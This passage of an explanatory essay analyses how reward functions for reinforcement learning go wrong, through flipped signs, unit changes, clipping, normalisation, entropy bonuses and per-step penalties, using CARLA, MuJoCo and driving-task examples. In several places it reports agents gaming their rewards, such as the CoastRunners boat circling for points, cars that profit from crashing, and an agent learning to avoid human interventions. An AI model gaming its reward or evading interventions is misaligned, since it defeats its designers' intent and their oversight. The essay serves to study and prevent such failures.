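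The online discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* began with the question of whether a flipped sign could make a much more capable AI system pursue the worst possible outcome. One commenter makes a similar point, arguing that this is very unlikely because the system would need a correct description of what people value and would have to be nearly perfect apart from the one error. The commenter also objects that GPT-2's output was nowhere near maximally bad. That is fair if "bad" means harmful, but the text was close to the worst the labelling instructions described.

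The researchers slept through the training run and noticed the problem only after it finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to stop production, so that any labeller could halt a faulty run. The suggestion implies that labellers were reading the output while the model trained. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training, they also sent out sets with two continuations from the current model and two from the original, and recorded which model's text people preferred. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers preferred the correctly trained sentiment model to the original 88% of the time. For a model that wrote only explicit text, the figure should have dropped towards zero. If the faulty run included this comparison, evidence of the problem was available while the researchers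 slept.

The sign of this term is still easy to get wrong. Hugging Face's explanation of OpenAI's code gives the KL term as β times the log ratio, without the minus sign, and adds it to the score. In its example, the log ratios of three tokens are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351, which sum to 0.261, and the score is 0.4. With β at 0.15, the correct reward is 0.4 − 0.039 = 0.361, but the printed formula gives 0.4 + 0.039 = 0.439. A reader who copied the formula would be training a model to write gibberish. Hugging Face's own program reproduces OpenAI's learning curves very closely, so the error is almost certainly only in the explanation.

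### Flipping a main term and flipping a minor one

A sign error in the main term is usually obvious to anyone who looks at the results. A participant in the catastrophe discussion reports having mistakenly trained systems on a negated objective many times, and says the systems failed to learn. OpenAI's model did learn, but anyone who read a single sample of its text would have noticed the error.

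A wrong sign has a different effect on a minor term. For example, a car might receive a progress reward of 1 per metre on a 1 km drive of 600 steps, and a comfort penalty of 0.1 for each step with hard acceleration. The table shows the returns with the correct signs, with the comfort term flipped and with the progress term flipped.

| Behaviour | Correct signs | Comfort flipped | Progress flipped |
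|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives, driving smoothly | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Arrives, accelerating hard at all 600 steps | 940 | 1,060 | −1,060 |

If the progress term has the wrong sign, the car does best by not driving, and the designer will start looking for a bug. The car still learns to drive to its destination when the comfort term is flipped, because arriving is worth at least 1,000 more than staying parked. The only error is that a jerky drive scores higher than a smooth one.

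In general, flipping the sign of term j changes a trajectory's return from G to G − 2wⱼFⱼ, where wⱼFⱼ is the term's contribution with the correct sign. The error is therefore twice as large as if the term were missing. Without a comfort term, the jerky drive's return would be 1,000, which is 60 too high, and with the flipped term it is 120 too high. Two trajectories swap rank only if the difference in their returns is smaller than twice the difference in that term's contribution, and in the same direction. This is true of most comparisons that matter when the flipped term is a main one, but for a minor term it is true only of trajectories that are otherwise nearly equal, such as two successful drives in different styles.

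During training, a plot of the car's return would rise to about 1,000 as it learned to reach the destination, then by up to another 6% as it learned to accelerate hard. The second rise would look like better driving because the plot uses the same faulty reward as the training, and the share of completed trips could stay at 100% during it. A return of 1,060 would be a clue that something is wrong, since the correct reward can't exceed 1,000 for this route. But the designer would have to know that maximum, and few rewards have one that is so easy to work out.

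The flipped term also rewards the car for taking longer, which a comfort penalty with the correct sign never does. If the car stretches the trip to 1,200 steps and accelerates hard at every one, the bonus doubles to 120.

### Bugs in widely used environments

If flipped minor terms are common, some should appear in the change histories of popular environments, the simulated tasks on which researchers train agents. The Farama Foundation estimates that hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks, which simulate robots with the MuJoCo physics engine. Version 5 of these tasks corrected several reward errors, but the listed errors concern when a term applies or what value it has, not its sign.

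The longest-lived of these errors affected the reward for being "healthy", which for the pendulum tasks means keeping the pole up. The agent received this reward at every step, even when it was unhealthy. The version history in the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* starts with version 0, which dates from 2016, and lists the fix only under version 5. Version 5 arrived with Gymnasium 1.0.0, which was out by 16 October 2024, when a sister project updated to it, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2024). The bug was probably there from the start, since the history never mentions its introduction, and if so it lasted about eight years.

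In the single-pendulum task, the mistake gave the agent only one undeserved point per fall, because the episode ends as soon as the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). A full episode is worth 1,000 points, so the extra point hardly affects which policy is best, but the Farama Foundation reports that learning became faster after the fix.

Another bug kept the penalty for contact forces at 0. Users reported the same symptom in older versions of Ant with newer releases of the software that connects MuJoCo to Python, where the contact forces always read 0. Version 5 also corrected the separate record of the control term, which sometimes held the contact penalty instead and sometimes left out the weight. A researcher checking each term for mistakes could have been reading the wrong numbers.

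Catalogues of faults are not much more informative about sign errors. *muPRL* (2024) presents a tool for mutation testing, which plants artificial faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. The tool bases these faults on a taxonomy of real ones in reinforcement learning programs. Its reward faults include poorly designed functions, functions that do not cover everything the agent might do, and missing or unnecessary normalisation. An inverted sign could count as poor design, but that category would not show how often signs are inverted.

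There is therefore little direct evidence on sign errors. It consists mainly of OpenAI's one-paragraph account, informal recollections, and a user study in which some participants gave a negative value to a state they wanted the agent to reach. The public record probably omits many cases, because programmers tend to fix a flipped main term before anyone else sees the code, and a flipped minor term may never be noticed. The healthy-reward bug went uncorrected for years in code that a large research community was using, so the lack of sign errors in these change histories is only weak evidence that they are rare.

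## How do units and rescaling change which term dominates?

A term with the right sign can still be far too large or too small. Its size depends on the unit of the measurement, on whether the formula uses the measurement itself or its change since the last step, and on what the training code does to the reward afterwards. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the driving simulator of that name, uses a reward whose largest weight is 50 million times its smallest.

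### The CARLA reward, term by term

At every step the car receives

rₜ = 1000(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + 0.05(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) − 0.00002(cₜ − cₜ₋₁) − 2(sₜ − sₜ₋₁) − 2(oₜ − oₜ₋₁)

Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe d as the distance travelled towards the goal, but the formula rewards a decrease in d, so they must mean the remaining distance. The table shows what each term adds to the undiscounted return of a 1 km drive.

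| Term | Measurement | Weight | Contribution over 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | remaining distance d, in km | 1,000 | +1,000 |
| Speed | v, in km/h | 0.05 | +3 if the car arrives at 60 km/h, 0 if it stops at the goal |
| Damage | accumulated collision damage c, no unit given | 0.00002 | −0.00002 for a total loss, if c runs from 0 to 1 |
| Sidewalk | share of the car over the sidewalk, 0 to 1 | 2 | −2 at most |
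| Opposite lane | share of the car over the opposite lane, 0 to 1 | 2 | −2 at most |

The weight of 1,000 on progress looks large only because distance is measured in kilometres. Knox and colleagues write the same term in metres with a weight of 1. In either form, progress accounts for more than 99% of the return of a successful drive, and no other term in the table counts for more than three metres of progress.

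### What is the unit of collision damage?

The damage row depends on Knox and colleagues' assumption that damage ranges from 0 to 1, which means that wrecking the car lowers the reward by 0.00002. Dosovitskiy and colleagues give that range for the sidewalk and lane terms but none for damage. Elsewhere they describe the simulator's collision measurement as the cumulative impact from hitting cars, pedestrians and static objects, which sounds like a physical quantity.

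The simulator's later documentation supports this reading. According to CARLA's *Measurements*, the collision value is the total impulse of all collisions in the episode, in kg·m/s. Impulse equals the change in momentum, so a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and stops receives an impulse of 25,000 kg·m/s. The penalty is therefore 25,000 × 0.00002 = 0.5.

That documentation covers a later version, however. The developers switched to kg·m/s in CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018), replacing what they called "strange units". CARLA's changelog places the 2017 paper's benchmark in version 0.7.1, before the switch, and does not record the old collision unit. The simulator runs on Unreal Engine, whose default unit of length is the centimetre, according to its maker, Epic Games. In the forum thread *What is the unit of AddForce?*, a user works out that the engine's forces are in kg·cm/s².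 If the old impulses were in kg·cm/s, the same crash would register as 2.5 million and reduce the reward by 50. This is only an inference, and Epic Games also lists newtons as the default unit of force, which would suggest kg·m/s instead.

The next table compares the three possibilities. For the pedestrian, we assume a mass of 70 kg and a car that keeps moving after the impact. The last column uses the audit's scenario of a crash halfway along a 1 km route.

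| Unit of damage | Cost of hitting a wall | Cost of hitting a pedestrian | Return, crash halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 at most | 501 |
| kg·m/s | 0.5 | 0.02 | 500.5 |
| kg·cm/s | 50 | 2.2 | 451 |

The crash penalty varies by a factor of 2.5 million across the readings, but the audit's conclusion stays the same because a parked car gets 0. The third reading is probably closest to what the designers intended, since a weight of 0.00002 is natural for a number in the millions but strange for one between 0 and 1.

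Impulse is also a poor measure of harm. A pedestrian is light, so hitting one changes the car's momentum far less than hitting a wall does, and under the third reading the collision penalty only cancels the reward for 2.2 metres of progress. Dosovitskiy and colleagues were surprised that their reinforcement learning agent hit pedestrians less often than their other two systems did, and suggested the "large negative reward" for such collisions as a possible reason, but no plausible unit makes that term large.

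The agent lost more from the end of the training episode, because a collision stopped it from making any further progress. At 20 km/h and ten steps per second, the car earns about 0.56 per step, and with γ at 0.99 an unlimited future of such steps is worth about 56. But the agent lost just as much by hitting cars and static objects, which it did often. All three systems hit pedestrians less often than they hit cars, and a simpler explanation is that the simulated pedestrians try to avoid cars.

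### How a unit changes without anyone editing the reward

The 2018 release could have changed this reward for anyone who updated the simulator and kept the old weights. The simulator now reported speeds in m/s instead of km/h, so reaching 60 km/h would have added 0.83 to the reward instead of 3. If the collision unit also changed from kg·cm/s to kg·m/s, the crash penalty fell from 50 to 0.5. If distances were now in metres, the old weight of 1,000 would have produced a reward of a million for a 1 km drive. The lane and sidewalk terms would not have changed, because they are shares and have no unit.

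The switch was also incomplete. Version 0.8.0 reported the car's own speed in m/s but still sent speed limits in km/h, which the developers fixed in 0.8.1. On a road marked 30 km/h, a speeding penalty that compared the two numbers directly would begin at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The term would contribute nothing in ordinary driving, however large its weight.

An earlier bug removed the effect of one term completely. The changelog for version 0.4.3 lists a fix to an "issue with reward" in which the simulator had not been sending the overlap with the other lane to the client, the program that controls the car. As with the contact penalty in Ant, the formula contained the term but the agent trained without it. Documentation can mislead even when the signal works. *Measurements* describes the lane overlap as a percentage, whereas the 2017 paper defines it as a fraction. A designer who expected values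 up to 100 would think that a weight of 2 subtracted 200 from the reward, rather than 2, for crossing completely into the other lane.

The other audited rewards also differ in their units. CIRL rewards speed in km/h, and the roundabout reward uses m/s. Under the audit's assumptions, half a kilometre at 60 km/h earns 18,000 in CIRL. With speed in m/s it would earn 5,000, against the same collision penalty of 100. The roundabout reward measures angles in radians, and Toromanoff and colleagues' reward measures them in degrees. The choice of unit matters more when a formula squares the measurement, because this also squares the conversion factor. The roundabout reward subtracts half the square of the steering angle. For an angle of 10 degrees, this is 0.015 with the angle in radians but would be 50 in degrees, about 3,300 times as much.

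One remedy is to remove the unit before applying the weight. In highway-env, a collection of simple driving tasks, the Farama Foundation often uses

R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

The fraction runs from 0 to 1 whether v is in km/h or m/s, so a and b are directly comparable within a single step. But the choice of range still acts as a hidden weight. Driving 1 m/s faster earns a/10 if the range is 20 to 30 m/s, but only a/30 if it is widened to 0 to 30 m/s.

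### Why terms written as changes cancel out

Every term in the CARLA reward uses the change in a measurement since the previous step. When γ is 1, the changes add up to the final value minus the initial value, and everything in between cancels. For the opposite lane, the total is

−2 Σₜ (oₜ − oₜ₋₁) = −2(o_end − o_start)

A car that crosses completely into the opposite lane loses 2. When it returns to its own lane, o falls from 1 to 0 and the formula adds the 2 back, so the excursion carries no net penalty, whether it lasts one second or one minute. The term therefore penalises a car only for being in the wrong lane when the episode ends.

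With discounting, the refund comes later and is worth slightly less than the charge. Knox and colleagues report that the first author of the CARLA paper suspects γ was 0.99. They inferred steps of 0.1 seconds from other work with the simulator, and the paper's own mention of ten frames per second agrees. Five seconds in the opposite lane is 50 steps, so the cost, counted from the moment of crossing, is

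2 − 2 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 2 − 1.21 = 0.79

This is the same as penalising each step in the wrong lane by 2 × (1 − γ), or 0.02. In those five seconds at 60 km/h, the car covers 83 metres and receives a reward of about 83 before discounting. If the formula had used −2oₜ instead of the change in oₜ, the undiscounted penalty would have been 100, even though the weight is 2 in both versions.

The cancellation follows a pattern known from reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding the change in any function of the state to the reward, with γ multiplying the later value, does not change which policies are best. In episodic tasks, the function must also have the same value at every terminal state. The CARLA terms have this form except that they omit γ. This omission produces the 0.02, but the lane term still has almost no influence on the best policy.

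For distance, by contrast, the cancellation is useful. A car that drives in a circle gains reward on the way towards the goal and loses the same amount on the way back, so it cannot accumulate reward indefinitely. Abouelazm and colleagues note that terms based on speed or distance travelled can reward a car for driving away from its goal, which this term does not do. The form also suits damage, because the accumulated total never falls within an episode and so the penalty is never cancelled. It does not suit speed, because a car that accelerates and brakes twenty times earns nothing from the speed term overall, and one that races through the finish earns 3 more than one that stops there.

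The trained agent did spend a lot of time in the wrong lane. On the hardest task, in the training town and weather, Dosovitskiy and colleagues recorded one such infraction every 0.18 km, compared with every 33.4 km for an agent that imitated recorded driving. They counted a new infraction every two seconds, so one long excursion counted several times. The result is consistent with a near-zero penalty, but it is weak evidence that the penalty was the cause, because the agent drove badly overall. It completed only 7% of these drives and hit a static object every 0.42 km. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the difficulty of the task and the lack of extensive tuning, among other things.

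*CaRL* (2025), a more recent project in the same simulator, avoids most of these fixed trade-offs between terms in different units. It rewards only progress along the route. A major infraction such as a collision ends the episode, and a minor one such as speeding multiplies the progress reward by a reduction factor for as long as it lasts. If the factor for driving in the opposite lane were 0.5 (an invented value), five seconds there at 60 km/h would lose the car half the reward for 83 metres of progress. Changing from metres to kilometres would rescale the reward and the loss equally. The car also doesn't get the lost reward back when the infraction ends. A collision still carries an implicit penalty, which is the reward for the progress the car gives up, and this shrinks as the car nears its destination.

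### Clipping makes large penalties equal to small ones

Training code often changes the reward before the agent learns from it. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1, for example, replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. DeepMind's DQN agent, which made the method well known in the 2010s, played many Atari games with the same training settings, and clipping kept high-scoring games from producing much larger updates than low-scoring ones. Clipping may do little harm in a game that is mostly about collecting points, but it can erase the priorities a designer has expressed through the size of the reward weights.

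The intersection reward by Isele and colleagues shows how much can change. Clipping leaves its small step cost and its bonus for getting across alone, but turns the −10 for a collision into −1. A completed crossing still returns 0.8 and a parked car still gets −1, but a crash on the tenth step now returns

9 × (−0.01) − 1 = −1.09

The success rate at which driving and parking have the same expected return becomes

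p = (−1 + 1.09) / (0.8 + 1.09) = 0.048

The reward as written favours driving only if the success rate is at least 0.835, or about five attempts in six. After clipping, the agent would train on a reward that favours driving if one attempt in 20 succeeds. Raising the collision penalty would not help, because clipping also reduces a penalty of 180,000, the amount needed to match a drunk teenager's collision rate, to −1.

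Clipping can also damage a positive term. Under the roundabout reward, a car driving at 5 m/s gets 4.9 per step, and a complete drive of 250 steps returns 1,225. A car that crawls at 1.1 m/s gets 1.0 per step and returns 500 by the time limit, when it is 55 metres into the 125-metre route. If the code clips each step's reward to at most 1, both cars get 1 per step. The complete drive then returns only 250, while the crawling car still returns 500 because it runs for twice as many steps, so the best policy is to crawl and not finish the route.

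Clipping would have a stranger effect on the CARLA lane term, making the penalty depend on how abruptly the car crosses the line. At 20 km/h the car earns 0.56 per step. If it crosses the line completely within one step, its reward is 0.56 − 2 = −1.44, which is clipped to −1. When it returns, its reward is 0.56 + 2 = 2.56, which is clipped to 1. Those two steps total 0 instead of 1.11, so clipping accidentally penalizes the excursion. A more realistic car drifts across over ten steps, each of which changes the reward by only 0.2. The rewards then stay within the limits, and the penalty for leaving the lane and the bonus for returning cancel, as they do without clipping.

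### What does dividing by the standard deviation preserve?

A gentler method keeps a running estimate of the standard deviation, σ, of the rewards or returns and divides every reward by it. If σ is 50, a crash at −100 becomes −2 and a progress reward of 1 becomes 0.02. The ratio is still 100 to 1, and the ranking of policies by return is the same.

Rescaling all rewards changes the size of the learning steps. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, an update is proportional to the return, so dividing all rewards by 50 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 50. Modern optimisers partly compensate by rescaling the updates. Many algorithms also train a second network to predict the return, which is easier when returns are near 1 than when they range up to 1,000. PopArt, a method developed as an alternative to clipping, normalises these predictions and adjusts the network's last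 layer so that the predicted returns, converted back to their original scale, stay the same when σ changes.

Small variations on the method change the task. One is to subtract the running mean as well. If the mean under the intersection reward is −0.05 per step, subtracting it adds 0.05 to every step. A completed crossing of 20 steps then rises from 0.8 to 1.8, while a parked car rises from −1 to 4 over its 100 steps. Parking becomes the best policy because it lasts longest. Another variation is to clip after dividing. If σ is 0.1 and the limit is 10, the collision reward of −10 becomes −100 after division and −10 after clipping, which is equivalent to a penalty of only 1 in the original units.

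Dividing each term by its own standard deviation is worse, because it cancels the weights. If a collision happens at one step in 1,000, a penalty of 10 has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so normalising turns it into −32. A penalty of 100 has a standard deviation ten times as large, so it also becomes −32. As the agent improves and collisions fall to one step in 100,000, either penalty becomes about −316 without anyone changing it. A designer who wants to normalise terms separately has to apply the weights afterwards.

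The normalisation used in group-based methods such as GRPO, now common in language-model training, has a related effect. These methods generate several answers to the same prompt, subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a small penalty for length. In a group of one correct and one wrong answer with no length penalties, the rewards are 1 and 0, which become +1 and −1. In a group of two correct answers with length penalties of 0.01 and 0.03, the rewards are 0.99 and 0.97, which also become +1 and −1. The second group pushes the model towards brevity as strongly as the first pushes it towards correctness, although the difference in reward is 50 times smaller. Length therefore gains influence as the model improves, because more groups contain only correct answers.

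### With an entropy bonus, the overall scale matters

Rescaling the whole reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as the Farama Foundation also notes for highway-env, but only if the agent maximises the return alone. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for robot control, maximises the average of

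Σₜ γᵗ [rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ))]

where H is the entropy and α is its weight. Multiplying the reward by ten while α stays the same is equivalent to dividing α by ten. The entropy bonus is in effect one more term in the weighted sum, and rescaling the designer's terms changes their ratio to it.

For a single choice between two actions whose returns differ by Δ, the best policy under this objective takes the better action with probability

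1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/α))

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their agent with A3C and gave its entropy bonus a weight of 0.01. Suppose the agent can either spend five seconds in the opposite lane, for a penalty of 0.79, or stay out of it, and nothing else differs. At this weight, the best policy practically never enters the opposite lane. If the training code divided the reward by 100, the penalty would be 0.0079, and the best policy would enter the lane 31% of the time. If damage is measured on a 0-to-1 scale, its penalty is too small even without this division. Without the entropy bonus, the best policy would always choose the undamaged drive over an otherwise equal one with a damage penalty of 0.00002. With the bonus, it chooses the undamaged drive 50.05% of the time.

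In soft actor-critic, the agent also collects the entropy bonus at every step, so a long episode can be worth more than a short one. In the intersection example with α at 0.1 and γ at 1, a waiting car that chooses at random between two equally harmless actions has an entropy of 0.69. This earns it a bonus of 0.069 per step, which exceeds the delay penalty of 0.01, so its return over 100 steps is +5.9. A car that crosses in 20 steps gets 0.8 plus at most 1.4 from the same kind of randomness, so waiting has the higher return. Multiplying the reward by 100 without changing α makes crossing better, with a return of at least 80 compared with about −93 for waiting.

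Many versions of soft actor-critic automatically adjust the entropy weight α to hold the entropy near a target. When the reward grows by a factor of 100, α tends to grow by the same factor, which largely removes the dependence on scale. With a fixed α, changing the unit of the whole reward also changes how randomly the agent should behave.

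## How do small per-step terms outweigh a one-time penalty?

A car receives a collision penalty once, but it receives a time penalty at every step until the episode ends. Over hundreds of steps, a small time penalty can add up to more than the collision penalty. A crash can then raise the return, because it ends the episode and prevents further time penalties.

### When does a crash cost less than waiting?

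Suppose a car is standing behind a blocked road and cannot safely drive on. Standing still costs c per step, and a crash costs C and ends the episode. Waiting n steps therefore costs cn, and crashing now gives the higher return when

C < c·n

With discounting, the penalty k steps from now counts as cγᵏ. The total for n steps is a geometric series, and the condition becomes

C < c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

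The right-hand side approaches c/(1 − γ) as n grows but never reaches it. If C is at least c/(1 − γ), crashing is never worthwhile, however long the wait.

Two of the audited rewards have a collision penalty of 10 but very different time penalties. In their roundabout task, Chen and colleagues subtract 0.1 at every 0.1-second step to discourage the car from standing still. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) subtracts 0.01 at every 0.2-second step in its intersection task.

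The roundabout agent chooses an action only every 0.4 seconds, and according to Knox and colleagues its γ of 0.99 applies once per decision. Each decision collects four step penalties, or 0.4, and the 50-second time limit allows 125 decisions. Standing still until time runs out therefore costs

0.4 × (1 − 0.99¹²⁵) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 28.6

The table compares the two tasks, assuming that the intersection agent's γ, also 0.99, applies at every step.

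| | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of standing still for one second | 1 | 0.05 |
| Wait that costs as much as a collision, γ = 1 | 10 s | 200 s |
| Time limit | 50 s | 20 s, or 60 s with an obstructed view |
| Cost of waiting until the limit, γ = 1 | 50 | 1 or 3 |
| Cost of waiting until the limit, γ = 0.99 | 28.6 | 0.63 or 0.95 |
| Cost of an endless wait, γ = 0.99 | 40 | 1 |

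At the intersection, the time penalty alone never makes a certain crash worthwhile. The car would have to wait more than three times as long as the longer time limit allows, and with discounting even an endless wait adds up to a penalty of only 1. At the roundabout, the penalty for standing still equals the crash penalty after ten seconds, or after about 11.5 seconds with discounting. Leaving the lane also ends the episode, but its penalty is only 1, the same as for one second of standing still.

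The break-even hardly matters on a clear road, because a complete drive around the roundabout returns 1,225. Waiting 20 seconds for a gap in traffic lowers the return by only 20, so a car that can drive well afterwards should wait. The break-even matters where driving on is unsafe and waiting doesn't help, either because the road stays blocked or because the agent drives so badly that it will crash whenever it sets off. Each second of delay then lowers the return by 1 and gains nothing. The speed reward adds to the incentive to crash. At 5 metres per second the car earns 4.9 per step, so a run-up of three steps, or 1.5 metres, more than offsets the collision penalty.

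Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with such an effect but don't establish it. Their best agent failed in 21 of 50 test drives in dense traffic, and seven of those failures happened before it got past the entrance, where a car often has to wait for a gap. An agent that earned more reward by not waiting would fail there, but so would one that misjudged the speed of other cars, which is roughly the explanation Chen and colleagues give.

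### How many seconds is a collision worth?

The break-even above is for a crash that is certain. More often, a driver can save a little time by taking a little more risk. If the probability of a collision rises by Δp and the trip becomes Δn steps shorter, the trade pays when

c·Δn > C·Δp

This ignores a crash's other effects, such as its effect on the arrival bonus. At the intersection, one percentage point of extra collision risk lowers the expected reward by 0.1, as much as ten steps (2 seconds) do. At the roundabout, the same extra risk lowers it as much as standing still for a tenth of a second.

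So the intersection reward can still favour a driver that crashes. In one set of tests, where roadside obstacles blocked the car's view, Isele and colleagues compared a learned driver, which could wait, creep forward or go, with a rule-based driver that also crept forward and went when the estimated time to a collision was long enough. The rule-based driver never crashed, but its successful crossings took almost 29 seconds on average, against 12 to 16 for the learned driver, and it ran out of time in 12 to 17% of attempts.

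Isele and colleagues do not list returns for these tests, but they report success rates and times, which are enough to estimate the returns. The estimates below use γ = 1 and assume that a crash happens at the average completion time of a successful crossing.

| Length of the obstacle | Rule-based: collisions | Rule-based: return | Learned: collisions | Learned: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0% | −0.84 | 7.1% | −0.37 |
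| 60 m | 0% | −0.88 | 7.1% | −0.58 |
| 90 m | 0% | −0.75 | 3.7% | −0.21 |

The learned driver has the higher return in all three cases, even though the collision penalty C is a thousand times the per-step term c. Discounting at 0.99 does not change the order, but raising the collision penalty from 10 to 25 would reverse it in every case. The collision rates are higher than they would be in ordinary traffic because the other cars in these tests could not brake. Even so, few people would choose a driver that crashes in one crossing out of 14 to save 17 seconds and avoid some timeouts.

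### The unwritten part of a crash penalty

A crash also takes away whatever the agent would have earned or paid afterwards. If V is the average return from carrying on, the full cost of ending the episode now is

C + V

If continuing means a penalty of c on each of n more steps, its value V is −cn, and crashing gives a higher return than continuing exactly when the crash penalty C is less than cn. If continuing brings reward, V is positive, and crashing lowers the return by more than C.

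A car that crashes at the start of its drive around the roundabout loses 1,225 in future reward plus the crash penalty of 10, for a total of 1,235. If it crashes with one second left, it loses only 49 in future reward, for a total of 59. The total loss is therefore smallest just before the goal, although a collision there injures people just as badly. A car that crashes late also keeps the reward it has already collected, which is why so many of the audited reward functions rank driving halfway and then crashing above staying parked.

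Some designers deliberately use lost future reward as a penalty. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, ends the episode when the character falls and gives it zero reward for the remaining time. The paper describes this as another way to discourage unwanted behaviour. It works because the rewards the character misses are positive.

The same penalty can arise unintentionally. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies an agent that learns from the interventions of a human expert, who can stop it when it is about to go wrong. One test set the reward for interventions to zero but still ended the episode at each one. The agent learned to avoid interventions anyway, because the loss of future reward dominated every other term. It drifted away from its initial policy, and its success rate collapsed.

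### How can circling pay more than finishing?

Reaching the goal usually ends the episode, as a crash does, so an agent that earns reward at each step can lose as much future reward by succeeding as by crashing. Knox gives the example of an agent on a grid that gets +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. The designer presumably wants the agent to reach the goal quickly, but an agent next to the goal can step away for 0, step back for +1, and repeat this until the episode ends.

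Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out when such a loop beats finishing. Finishing pays 1 at once. The loop pays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

The loop is worth at least 1 whenever γ is 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 49.7, so a designer who wanted to keep the +1 would need to add a bonus of more than 48.7 for reaching the goal.

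The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

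Small per-step rewards can also outweigh a one-time reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), an agent was trained to find situations in which a mobile robot causes a collision, and it received more reward for riskier situations. The agent learned to create medium-risk situations repeatedly, because their total reward exceeded the reward for one collision. Ending the episode after a long period without a collision reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers then scored each episode by its highest reward instead of the sum, and found no further cases. The agent also found more collisions and a wider variety of them. Using the maximum suits a search for the single worst moment, but it would work poorly for scoring a drive, where a second collision should also count.

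Human teachers can create the same incentive. Knox and Stone observed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that people training an agent give more positive than negative reward. At high discount factors, this leads to what they call the "positive circuits" problem, in which the agent collects more reward by going round in a loop than by reaching the goal.

*PokeRL* (2026) reports how often an agent looped while learning the video game Pokémon Red. Without countermeasures, 41.2% of 1,000 episodes contained too many visits to one tile or too many repeated actions. With several anti-loop measures, the figure was 4.7%. These numbers do not measure how often the reward made looping the best policy, because an agent that has learned very little also walks in circles.

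There is an exact condition for a progress reward that never pays for a loop. Let F(x, y) be the reward for moving from progress x to progress y. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents that work from images, proves that F adds up to zero over every closed loop if and only if

F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x)

for some function h. One direction is the cancellation already seen in the CARLA reward. For the other, define h(x) as F(0, x). The loop from 0 to x and back must total zero, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). The loop from 0 to x to y and back to 0 must also total zero, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, which is the formula. On Knox's grid, it means that a move away from the goal has to cost as much as a move towards it earns.

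This stops the circling, but a car that crashes still keeps the reward it has collected. If h is the distance covered, a crash halfway along a 125-metre route leaves the car with 62.5. When such a term is meant only as reward shaping, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy of setting h to zero at every terminal state. If h is instead minus the remaining distance, it then starts at −125 and ends at 0 whether the car arrives or crashes. The car collects 125 either way, so the shaping no longer affects which outcome is better.

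### Adding a constant to every step

A time penalty and a bonus for each step the agent survives are both constants added to every reward. Such a constant matters only if the agent can change the length of the episode.

In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because a constant b adds b/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. Suppose one policy gets −1 at every step and another gets −2. At γ = 0.99, their returns are −100 and −200. Adding 3 to every reward changes these to +200 and +100, so the first policy is still better by 100. The ranking also stays the same when all episodes last T steps, since each undiscounted return rises by bT.

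*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a task in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. With a reward of −1 per step and a limit of ten steps, staying returns −10 and leaving at the first step returns −1, so leaving immediately is the best policy. Adding 2 to every reward changes these returns to +10 and +1, which makes leaving immediately the worst policy.

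*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves the general result and gives the same reversal for a grid with a goal. At −1 per step the best policy is the shortest route, and at +1 per step every optimal policy avoids the goal. The paper studies rewards that an algorithm learns from people's choices between short clips of equal length. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes both clips' totals equally, so the choices can't reveal the constant, and the researchers report that this limitation showed up dramatically in their own experiments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests adding endless zero-reward transitions after each episode ends, so that all trajectories have the same length and zero has a fixed meaning.

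The constant that reverses a hand-written reward can be tiny. At the intersection, adding b to every step makes waiting for all 100 steps better than crossing at once in 20 when

−1 + 100b > 0.8 + 20b

which holds for any b above 0.0225. The collision penalty, over 400 times as large, doesn't enter the comparison because neither car crashes.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every step without a collision among the reward terms in published work. A car earns this bonus even while standing still, so a term that appears to emphasise safety also rewards waiting. At this intersection, a bonus of 0.03 per step would make waiting until the time limit better than crossing at once. The best policy would be to stand still for about 16 seconds and cross just before time runs out.

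### Experiments with a constant reward

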